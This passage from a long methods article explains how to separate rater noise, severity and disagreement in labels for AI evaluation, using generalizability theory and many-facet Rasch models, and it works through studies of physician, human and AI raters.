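In the five-rater example, the remainder of 0.50 mixes a rater-by-response interaction with one-time error. B may have a lasting preference for household remedies, which would be an interaction. Or B may have been in a hurry and missed the rice, and would give a different score tomorrow. With one label per rater and response, no statistical method can separate the two, so the developer has to ask B to score the same response again.

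Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein draw much the same distinctions in their 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, summarise the book's terms, which correspond to variance components as follows:

| Term in *Noise* | Variance component | Example |
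|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Rater | B scores everything 0.3 points low |
| Stable pattern noise | Rater by response | B always likes household remedies |
| Occasion noise | Differences between one rater's repeated labels | B was tired and missed the rice |

Pattern noise is the book's term for the last two together. The book measures noise as a standard deviation, so the pieces add up when squared:

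system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

"System" here means an institution, such as a court or a team of raters, not an AI system. In the five-rater example, level noise is √0.10 = 0.32 points, pattern noise is √0.50 = 0.71, and system noise is √(0.10 + 0.50) = 0.77. Pattern noise is usually larger than level noise in practice too, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise*.

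The benefit of comparisons depends on this split. In McKinsey Quarterly's interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that replacing an absolute scale with a relative one can remove a large part of the noise. A rater who compares two responses applies the same strictness to both, so level noise disappears. But if nothing else changes, reliability in the example rises only from 0.40 to 0.44, because most of the noise is pattern noise. This may be why the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study agreed only slightly more when they compared responses directly than when the researchers derived preferences from the students' scores.

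Repeated labels show whether to ask the same raters again or find new ones. Suppose 0.30 of the 0.50 is occasion noise and 0.20 is stable pattern noise. Asking one rater twice halves only the occasion noise, for a relative reliability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15) = 0.53. Asking two raters once each takes the same number of labels but halves both parts, which raises reliability to 0.62. Even if one rater scored each response a hundred times, reliability would stay below 0.67. A new rater is therefore at least as useful as a repeat, and repeats are mainly worth collecting in a small pilot to measure each part.

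The repeats also have to be fresh judgments. People may remember what they said last time, and an AI rater's earlier answer may be reused. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the models at first returned stored answers for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the AI raters look perfectly consistent.

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, dispute that stable pattern noise is noise. They call it a rater's judgment policy and argue that it often reflects honest differences in goals, values and training. They cite an experiment in which 40 accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers, and researchers worked out statistically how much weight each student gave to things like location or pay. Eleven of the students later tried to pick out their own weights from all 40 sets. Seven succeeded, while guessing would rarely produce even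 one or two matches.

The objection is convincing when raters want different things. Hwang's two experts, for example, weighed citations differently, so averaging their labels would produce a compromise that neither holds. The objection is less convincing when the question has a correct answer, such as whether rice dries phones. The variance components do not show which case applies, so the developer has to decide which differences count as error.

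### Limits of the method

Estimates of the rater component are imprecise when there are few raters. The example's 0.10 came from 500 scores, but only five rater averages. If strictness is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.86, so we can't tell from these data whether strictness is a minor source of error or the main one. Many studies have even fewer raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares seven AI raters with two human raters on essays by 30 people.

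The same problem affects any source of variance with few examples in the data. Even with 42 systems for the MT-Bench questions, Anand found that the confidence interval for the system component was wider than the estimate itself. Estimates of small components can also be negative, which is impossible for a real variance, and researchers usually report these as zero. Publishing intervals for the coefficients helps. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) publishes intervals calculated over the range of component values that fit the data.

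The mean-square formulas also assume that every rater scored every response, which is seldom true in real projects. Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*, describe British exams in which pairs of examiners mark overlapping sets of candidates, a design that is neither crossed nor nested. They had to adapt the standard method and analyse each exam question separately. Messing instead fits a mixed model, a type of regression that estimates all the components together.

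Generalizability theory assumes that effects add up on an evenly spaced scale, which is the hardest problem in applying it to feedback labels. For scores, the step from 1 to 2 must be as large as the step from 4 to 5. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, treating categories as evenly spaced numbers is usually defensible when there are at least five of them and the spacing is roughly even.

Pass/fail verdicts fit the ordinary model less well. If a response has a 50% chance of passing, its verdicts have a variance of 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. If it has a 95% chance, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048. The remainder therefore depends on how good the responses are, and components from a batch of weak responses may not apply to a batch of strong ones. Messing checked how much this matters by analysing right and wrong answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with both the ordinary model and one designed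 for yes/no data. Differences between questions accounted for about 72% of the variance in the ordinary model and 71% in the yes/no model, but prompt wording's share rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

In an additive model, a rater's strictness can also look like a dislike of particular responses. Suppose a strict rater divides every response's odds of passing by about 2.7. A borderline response's chance of passing falls 23 points, from 50% to 27%, but a good response's chance falls only 8 points, from 95% to 87%. An additive model treats strictness as the same drop for every response, so the difference between these drops is counted as a rater-by-response interaction. Yet the rater was equally strict with both responses, since the two drops are the same size in log-odds.

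## Measured sources of variance in physician and AI ratings

Borgohain and Mariathas used generalizability theory to study why physicians disagree about AI-written medical answers. Their data come from HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians check responses to health questions against written criteria. The 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 34 criteria. These verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one response judged on one criterion, and exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases. About 77% of the verdicts were "met", and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

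| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Like most sources, the physician component explains only a small share of the variance in a single yes/no verdict, but it can still distort comparisons between systems. Its variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.066, so a typical physician's pass rate is 6 or 7 percentage points above or below average. If one physician graded all of one system's responses and another physician graded all of a second system's, the two pass rates would typically differ by about 9 points even if the systems were equally good. A developer can avoid this by having many physicians grade each system.

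### What the residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model has no term for the case, so the 81.8% residual contains differences between responses that physicians agree on, as well as disagreement. Suppose two physicians both find that one response meets the criterion "advises the user to see a doctor" and that another doesn't. The difference between the two responses still goes into the residual, because neither the physician nor the criterion explains it. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the whole residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, which would make all of it disagreement.

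The published disagreement rate makes it possible to estimate how much of the residual is agreement. Two physicians judging the same case gave different verdicts about 22% of the time. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the squared difference between two verdicts is 1 when physicians disagree and 0 when they agree, so it averages 0.22. The average squared difference between two random values is twice their variance, so:

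variance within a case = 0.22 / 2 = 0.11

Differences in how severely physicians rate account for 0.004 of the disagreement, leaving 0.106 from all other sources. The remaining 0.042 of the 0.148 residual reflects differences between responses that the physicians agree on.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 0.029 | 16% |
| Agreed differences between responses on the same criterion | 0.042 | 23% |
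| Physician severity | 0.004 | 2% |
| Other disagreement | 0.106 | 58% |

This split is a rough estimate and does not appear in the paper. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that they cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise, because no physician judged the same case twice, and that a fully crossed model would have been more appropriate. They suggest that the residual is large because particular responses interact with particular criteria. They take this to mean that those responses are ambiguous, but don't mention that physicians may agree that one response meets a criterion and another doesn't.

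The 23% may be too low. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, the criterion component halved and the residual stayed the same. If the other half of that component is also criterion-specific strictness, it should be counted as disagreement, and agreed differences between responses make up about 31% of the variance. Either way, all kinds of disagreement together account for about 61% of the variance and agreement for 39%.

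With the corrected figures, one physician's verdict has a reliability of about 0.28 to 0.34 for telling responses apart on the same criterion. Two physicians raise this to between 0.43 and 0.51, and reaching 0.80 would take 8 to 11, which is expensive but possible. If the whole residual were noise, adding physicians would not help, because their verdicts would contain no information about which responses meet a given criterion.

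In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers from five models were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time, compared with 78% in HealthBench. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60, while the HealthBench figures imply about 0.39. Correctness may be easier to judge than some HealthBench criteria, such as whether a response hedges appropriately. The answers may also have been easier to tell apart, since two of the five models were small and mostly wrong.

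### Which cases physicians dispute

Borgohain and Mariathas could use tags that physicians had assigned to the prompts in 8,526 cases during a separate exercise. The tags distinguish uncertainty that more information could resolve from genuine medical uncertainty.

| Tag on the prompt | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
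| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical uncertainty multiplied them by 1.01, which is no detectable effect. A possible explanation is that physicians can agree on whether a response describes an open medical question fairly, but find it harder to agree on how a response should handle missing context. If a parent asks whether a dose is safe without giving the child's weight, one physician may accept a general range and another may expect the chatbot to ask for the weight.

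Better prompts might reduce disputes more than Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. They note that the tags explain only about 3% of the variance in disputes and conclude that much of the disagreement is structural. But if the prompts with missing context had been disputed as rarely as those with no uncertainty, this subset would have had about 31% fewer disputes. The actual benefit could be smaller, because physicians may have judged the prompts with missing context on criteria that are harder to apply, and the analysis did not adjust for this.

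The criterion explained 3.9% of the variance in whether a case was disputed, or 6.9% in a model designed for yes/no data. Even the smaller figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in dispute rates across criteria, so physicians might dispute one criterion 14% of the time and another 31%. Wording is one possible reason for these differences.

Physicians disagreed no less on cases in their apparent specialty, though Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties from the cases each physician received. Models used to predict disputes from features such as length, or from numerical representations of the text, performed close to chance, sometimes slightly below it. Developers therefore can't yet use such predictions to send only the difficult cases to extra physicians.

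Disagreement may also depend on which system wrote the response. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians, 135 in total, independently judged 5,750 responses to Chinese medical cases. Agreement was poor on 28.6% of the responses from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 6% of those from the three systems with the highest agreement. Macro-F1, the agreement measure, gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. A good response has few unmet criteria, so a single disagreement about one of them can lower its macro-F1 sharply. Some of the gap could therefore come from imbalanced labels, which also affect kappa.

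### AI raters scoring essays and interviews

Three generalizability studies used AI raters to judge people's writing or speech. Their designs are unusually complete, but the percentages of variance they report may not apply to ratings of AI responses. Responses from competent models are often closer in quality than students' essays, which range from very weak to very good, so differences between raters account for a larger share of the variance in ratings of those responses.

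In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 30 students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails for an experimental version of a US school exam. Two trained human raters and seven AI raters gave each text an overall score from 0 to 6, plus separate scores for task completion, delivery and language use. The components for the overall email scores were:

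| Component | Human raters | AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Task | 0.103 | 0.000 |
| Rater | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Student by task | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Student by rater | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Task by rater | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Remainder | 0.088 | 0.396 |

The AI raters did not differ measurably from one another in overall severity, but they were harsh on different tasks. The unexplained variance was more than four times as large in the AI ratings as in the human ratings. For ranking students, one rater's score on one email had a reliability of 0.29 for AI and 0.53 for humans. When two raters scored all four texts, reliability was 0.71 for AI and 0.81 for humans.

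The separate scores were no more reliable than the overall score. For stories, one human rater's overall score on one text has a reliability of 0.57, calculated from the published variance components, compared with 0.39 to 0.43 for the three separate scores. Students' results varied more from task to task on the separate scores. For AI raters, both kinds of score were about equally reliable.

Adding AI raters to a human rater did not always improve reliability. For emails, one human and two AI raters were less reliable than one human and one AI rater, because all raters had equal weight and the second AI rater reduced the influence of the more reliable human. All these figures are imprecise because so few people were involved, and the AI raters were models from 2023 to early 2025.

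The other two studies had much more data. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI raters scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026), 11 AI models read 189 interviews and filled in a depression questionnaire for each participant, with different instructions, answer formats and versions of the transcript. Both researchers registered their analysis plans in advance.

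| Component | Essays | Depression interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Essay or participant | 56.7% | 10.5% |
| AI rater | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| AI rater by essay or participant | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| Instructions, answer format and transcript, including how they affected each AI rater's severity | held fixed | 38.5% |
| Everything else | 12.3% | 12.8% |

In Sunkavalli's study, the most lenient AI rater scored 30 points above the human reference on average and the harshest scored 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. All the AI raters' correlations with the human scores were still between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in severity does not affect a correlation. On a second set of English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the highest and lowest AI averages differed by 15% to 33%.

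Sunkavalli's variance components give one score from one AI rater a reliability of 0.72 for ranking essays on the same topic and 0.59 for comparing them with a fixed standard. Both figures may overstate reliability in ordinary use, because the sample deliberately included essays from across the range of human scores. Sunkavalli also calculated each rater's consistency with itself, which reached 0.80 with a single score for nine of the 12 raters and with two scores for the others. This calculation treats a rater's particular reactions to essays as signal, so it shows whether the same AI would give the same score again, but not whether another AI would.

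In Lin's study, differences between models explained almost three times as much variance as stable differences between participants. With one model, one set of instructions and one answer format, reliability was 0.37 for ranking participants and 0.11 for comparing them with a cut-off. Averaging over all 11 models, five sets of instructions and three formats raised these figures to 0.85 and 0.55. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of participants above the cut-off by a median of 21 percentage points.

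Much of this error came from differences in how severely the raters scored, and was fixable. Lin compared pairs of AI raters that were reasonably good at ranking participants with depression above those without. At the questionnaire's usual cut-off, the raters disagreed on 40% of participants. When Lin used the questionnaire answers of 40 participants to give each rater its own cut-off, disagreement on the other participants fell to 20%. The remaining disagreement was mostly about which participants were more depressed, which a new cut-off cannot resolve.

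Lin's models were fairly weak, with 1 to 21 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. Stronger models may differ less from one another. No clinicians rated the interviews, so it is unclear whether human raters would have agreed more than the models did. But the main result does not depend on a single developer's models. It also held in 86 new interviews, where differences between models explained 26.2% of the variance and differences between participants explained 13.0%.

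### AI raters scoring AI responses

Messing found large differences in severity between AI raters judging the safety of AI responses, and such differences appear on other tasks too. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer MT-Bench questions and take part in simulated mental-health conversations from another benchmark, MindEval. The same models then scored all the responses, including their own. The variance components, estimated separately for each system's responses, imply that differences in severity between the AI raters accounted for 18% to 29% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench and 32% to 73% on MindEval, where the conversations differed less in difficulty.

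Rater severity did not determine how stable the rankings were. On MindEval, four of the five raters ranked the systems identically. On MT-Bench, where severity accounted for a smaller share of the variance, three different systems came first depending on the rater. Some raters seem to have favoured particular systems. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, tied for first place in its own ratings and came last in the panel's.

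Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the raters, so that each scores an equal share of the responses. This requires no more ratings than using a single rater. In simulations with five ratings per MT-Bench question, a single randomly chosen rater picked a different winner than the full panel did 51% of the time, compared with 20% for rotation. Rotation evens out differences between raters, but it can't correct a preference they all share, such as a liking for long answers.

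Repeating a judgment with the same AI rater adds less variance, but it can still change the result. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three models three times each with identical instructions. When the models compared MT-Bench conversations, they agreed poorly with their own earlier choices (alpha 0.27 to 0.56). Alpha was 0.33 to 0.79 when they checked summaries for factual errors. Even the most consistent model gave the same MT-Bench verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. Sunkavalli's raters were much more consistent, perhaps because it is easier to score essays of very different quality consistently than to compare two similar conversations.

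Switching off random sampling can make an AI rater more consistent, but the resulting reliability figure may mean little. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI rater scored 20 responses twice and gave each the same score both times. Its reliability was therefore 1.000, and it would have been 1.000 even if the scores were meaningless. Rewording the instructions is a better test of reliability. In a simulation of a rater that always gave the same score for the same wording, reliability fell to 0.865 when the wording varied.

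Taking a majority vote among repeated judgments adds little because the AI rater tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using LLMBar, a set of response pairs designed to mislead raters. Errors in repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

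### New versions of the same AI rater

An AI rater can also change when its developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same companies and found a shift in average severity every time:

| Change of AI rater | Change in average essay score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
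| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen scores fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Sunkavalli used the models through an online service, so changes in the service's software could have caused part of the shifts. The service also withdrew Sonnet 4 before Sunkavalli could use it to score the English essays.

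Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this uncertainty by downloading fixed copies of three pairs of models. The models scored research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Qwen 3.6 scored about a third of a standard deviation more leniently than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 scored more harshly than Gemma 3 on a small set that included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, but the difference on the larger sample was small enough to be due to chance.

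The third update shows why checking the average score isn't enough. Mistral Small 3.2 was somewhat more lenient than version 3.1, but it also gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a developer had used the scores to select the top 30%, the update would have changed 59% of the selection. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the clean ones. Its scores no longer reflected these differences. Rewording the instructions partly fixed the problem, which did not occur when the same model judged code reviews.

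A newer AI rater may not be more accurate. Yang and colleagues used 18 statistical tests to compare successive models from two families on four sets of human judgments. Only two tests showed a clear improvement, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. None of the nine tests of new MiniMax releases showed one. The tests could have missed small improvements.

Developers can guard against shifts in scoring by having each new version score a fixed set of items before it scores anything else. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the 19-point shift required about 100. Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 ratings to also check for changes in the order of items and for scores bunching at one value. If only the average has moved, developers can adjust the new scores. If the order has changed, they have to rescore the old items. If most scores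 are identical, the new version is unusable with those instructions.

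## Many-facet Rasch models: separating rater severity from quality

Severity should be the easiest rater difference to correct, because it shifts all of a rater's labels in the same direction. But adding a fixed number of points to a strict rater's scores is a crude fix, because strictness lowers a borderline response's score more than an excellent one's. The many-facet Rasch model accounts for this by measuring strictness in log-odds instead of points. Georg Rasch published the original model for test questions in 1960, and John Michael Linacre extended it to raters in 1989.

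### The model

The model describes a rater's choice between two adjacent scores, k and the score just below it:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = response quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

P(k) is the probability that the rater gives score k. The logarithm is natural, and its unit is the logit. At 0 logits the two scores are equally likely, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7.

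- **Response quality** is what the developer wants to know.
- **Criterion difficulty** is how hard it is to score well on a criterion. Most responses will do well on "is polite", so it has a low difficulty.
- **Rater severity** is how strict the rater is, across all responses and criteria.
- **Threshold k** is how much harder it is to move from k − 1 to k than to make an average step on the scale.

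Suppose the wet-phone response has a quality of 1.5, and two raters score its safety advice, a criterion with a difficulty of 0.5. The threshold between scores 2 and 3 is 0. Rater A has a severity of 0, so the log-odds of a 3 over a 2 are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 1. If A gives either a 2 or a 3, the chance of a 3 is 2.72 / (1 + 2.72) = 0.73. Rater B is one logit stricter, so the log-odds fall to 0 and the chance to 0.50.

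Applying the formula to every step gives the probability of each score. The averages below are for a four-point scale with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5:

| Response | Average score from A | Average score from B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone response (quality 1.5) | 3.09 | 2.50 | 0.59 |
| Excellent response (quality 4.5) | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.12 |

B is equally strict with both responses, but this strictness lowers the excellent response's score less because that response is so close to the top of the scale. Adding 0.59 points to all of B's scores would therefore overcorrect the excellent response's score.

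The formula contains only differences, so the analyst has to decide where zero lies. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), an introduction by Thomas Eckes, sets average severity and average criterion difficulty to zero and lets average quality vary. Each rater's severity is then relative to the other raters, so a uniformly lenient panel and a uniformly strict one both have an average severity of zero.

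In Eckes's example, 18 examiners scored essays from TestDaF, a test of German as a foreign language, on three criteria. Although the examiners had extensive training, their severities spanned 4.64 logits. If an average examiner were equally likely to place a writer on either of two adjacent levels, the most lenient examiner would choose the higher level 90% of the time and the harshest 8% of the time.

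Raw averages would have hidden some of these differences. Examiners 10 and 14 gave almost the same average score, 3.48 and 3.45, but examiner 14 was 2.85 logits stricter and happened to get better essays. The model's "fair average", the score an examiner would give to a writer of average ability, was 3.94 for examiner 10 and 3.15 for examiner 14.

### Linked designs

The model can separate severity from quality only if the ratings connect the raters to one another. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, from the manual for Facets, Linacre's program for fitting these models, gives an example in which raters 1 and 2 score examinees 1 to 3, and raters 3 and 4 score examinees 4 to 7. If the second group gets lower scores, its examinees may be weaker or its raters may be stricter, and the data can't show which. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that one can raise or lower every measure in one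 group by the same amount without changing how well the model fits. Raw scores have the same problem, without any warning that it exists. According to Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes*, using them means assuming that all raters are equally severe.

Raters can be linked even when each piece of work has only one rater. Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration* describes a plan in which each person writes three essays and a different rater scores each one. The writers connect all the raters because the model gives each writer a single ability across the three essays. A developer who wants to rank AI systems can link raters through the systems in the same way. When the labels are for training, however, the model estimates a separate quality for each response, so a response with only one rater doesn't link any raters. Some responses then need two raters. It makes sense to check the links during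 labelling, while the developer can still reassign work.

If the labels have already been collected, the analyst can add an assumption instead. For example, if responses were randomly assigned to raters, the analyst can assume that each rater's batch was equally good on average and attribute any difference between raters' average scores to severity.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) used this assumption to find an improvement that raw scores had hidden. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of an AI system conducting job interviews, in roughly fortnightly batches from March to August 2026. Reviewer A worked on every batch. Reviewer B joined in May, scored about half of each batch from then on, and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's on the same batches. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the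 reviewers, using ordinary regression rather than a Rasch model, the rise was 0.102 a month. A's scores alone rose by 0.124 a month, so the improvement doesn't depend on the adjustment. It could still come from a change in the job candidates, or from both reviewers gradually becoming more lenient.

Reviewer B's severity varied too much across criteria for a single figure to describe it well. B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on response delays but only 0.13 harsher on the structure of the conversation, and flagged fewer critical failures than A. Zhang and Esposito found that the reviewers differed most on criteria that require a judgment of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video froze. A developer who corrects only for overall severity may therefore fix the wrong part of a system.

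### Why severity cancels in comparisons

When one rater compares two responses on the same criterion, severity drops out of the formula. Suppose a rater passes or fails responses X and Y separately, and exactly one of them passes. The log-odds that it is X are:

(quality of X − difficulty − severity) − (quality of Y − difficulty − severity) = quality of X − quality of Y

When a rater compares two outputs directly, the rater's severity cancels out, leaving the Bradley-Terry model, which developers already use to train reward models on preferences. If X is one logit better than Y, both strict and lenient raters will prefer X 73% of the time. Correcting for severity can therefore improve scores a lot, but it doesn't affect direct comparisons.

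A rater's severity affects how often separate verdicts on X and Y differ. If X has a quality of 1.5, Y has a quality of 0.5 and the difficulty is 0, a rater with a severity of 1 gives both the same verdict 47% of the time. A rater with a severity of 4 does so 90% of the time, nearly always because both fail. Asking that rater to compare X and Y directly would recover the lost information.

The cancellation also requires both labels to come from the same rater. If a developer builds preference pairs from scores, and a lenient rater scored X while a strict one scored Y, the difference in severity biases the preference toward X. Pairing only scores from the same rater avoids this.

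When every rater scores everything, differences in severity don't affect comparisons between average scores. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored 148 submissions of creative proposals, and the raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because it counts such gaps as disagreement, but correcting for severity left the comparison between teams unchanged. The raters' scores for the teams correlated at only 0.35 to 0.55, which a severity correction cannot improve.

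### Erratic raters, disordered scales and centrality

A fitted model predicts an average score for each rating, along with how much the score should vary around it. Analysts use these predictions to look for raters who behave unexpectedly. For each rating they compute:

z = (actual score − expected score) / expected standard deviation

Outfit is the average of z² over all of a rater's ratings. Infit is the sum of the squared differences between actual and expected scores, divided by the sum of the expected variances. Both should be about 1. A common rule is to accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, and stricter rules use a range of about 0.7 to 1.3.

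Isolated surprises raise outfit more than infit. Suppose rater B gives 19 unremarkable scores to responses of middling quality, then gives the excellent response from the earlier table a 2, when the model's expected score is 3.80. That score raises B's outfit to 1.86 but infit only to 1.26. B may simply have misread the response. A high infit would be more worrying because it usually means that surprises are spread across many ratings. Values well below 1 can also be a bad sign. Council of Europe guidance lists possible causes, such as a rater always giving middle scores or copying a colleague.

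Thresholds show whether raters use the scale as intended. A score of 3 is the most likely only when a response is good enough to pass the threshold from 2 to 3 but not the one from 3 to 4. If the second threshold is lower than the first, no response meets both conditions, so 3 is never the most likely score. Analysts call such thresholds disordered and usually fix them by merging the underused score with a neighbouring one.

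If each rater has their own thresholds, the model can also measure centrality, the habit of avoiding both ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe it in two conflicting ways. They write that raters who avoid high and low scores have thresholds that are close together, and then that a large standard deviation between thresholds indicates centrality. The formula shows that the second description is correct. Take two raters with the same severity on a four-point scale, and a response 2 logits above the middle:

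| Thresholds | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 18% | 80% |
| −3, 0, 3 | 66% | 24% |

A rater with widely spaced thresholds gives scores near the middle of the scale, and so would look harsh if judged only on good responses and lenient if judged only on bad ones.

### Nine AI raters on a hate-speech scale

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied these tools to nine AI raters, using social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. The comments were written by people, not AI systems, but few datasets have enough human labels for such a detailed comparison.

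To compare the AI raters with people, Sachdeva and Boudol kept the comment scores and question difficulties from the human ratings and estimated only the AI raters' severities and thresholds. Higher scores on this scale mean more hateful comments, so a rater with low severity flags comments readily. All nine AI raters were less severe than the median person. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52), so newer models may be closer to people.

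The AI raters made opposite errors on different questions, which the overall figure doesn't show. They were quicker to call a comment hate speech than their general severity would predict, but mostly slower to call it dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. For one comment, 65% of people but only 22% of AI raters said that it dehumanized its target. A single correction for each AI rater would make them even slower to apply these last three labels.

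On the question about violence, the AI raters' thresholds were disordered even though alpha was 0.758, which many researchers would accept. This can happen when raters agree on which comments call for violence but rarely use the answers between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". Alpha is high because the raters agree, but the disordered thresholds show that a five-point scale adds little to a yes/no question. The problem also occurs with human raters, and the version of the scale for their ratings had already reduced the questions on violence, genocide and dehumanization to two answers each.

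Sachdeva and Boudol also tested for bias toward subgroups by adding a term for each combination of AI rater and target group. If the term differs reliably from zero, the rater is stricter or more lenient about that group than its general severity predicts. Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant. All nine AI raters flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. But the expected values come from human ratings. If people underrate hostility toward Muslims, an unbiased AI rater would produce the same result, so the test can detect a difference between AI and human raters but can't identify which side is biased.

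The same approach works for the wording and layout of instructions. Reversing the order of the ten questions made most of the AI raters less likely to flag content as hateful. The change was statistically significant for only the four least capable models, but large for some of them. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers fell by almost half.

### A changed ranking of summarization systems

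A Rasch analysis can also change which AI system appears best. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings from OpenAI's summarization project, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several AI models, human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. On the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. The researchers attribute the low values partly to the large number of 7s.

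By raw average, T5 ranked first among the AI models, a model trained on human-written news summaries came second, and a model trained on human feedback came third. After the Rasch analysis, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because their raters were lenient.

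That conclusion is doubtful, because they fitted a separate model for each system and don't describe any step for putting the 19 results on one scale. Suppose two systems both have a quality of 2 logits. Raters with severities of 0 and 1 score the first system, and raters with severities of 1 and 2 score the second. If each model sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, the first system's quality comes out as 1.5 and the second's as 0.5, so the difference in rater severity appears as a difference in quality.

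Using separate models would be less of a problem if the same raters had scored every system. But then severity could hardly have distorted the raw ranking, because a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average. This is close to what happened, since most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. Whether or not the raters were the same, the new ranking is weak evidence that harsh raters had lowered the raw ranks of the models trained on human feedback.

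Other features of the analysis could have changed the order. Logits stretch the top of the scale, where most of these scores lie, so a system with many near-perfect summaries gains more than it would in a raw average. A simpler model with no rater terms also moved one of the human-feedback models from third place among the AI models to second. Rater 10, singled out in the analysis for centrality, may avoid the ends of the scale, but widely spaced threshold estimates can also result from having few ratings at some scores, and many of the centrality estimates rest on small samples.

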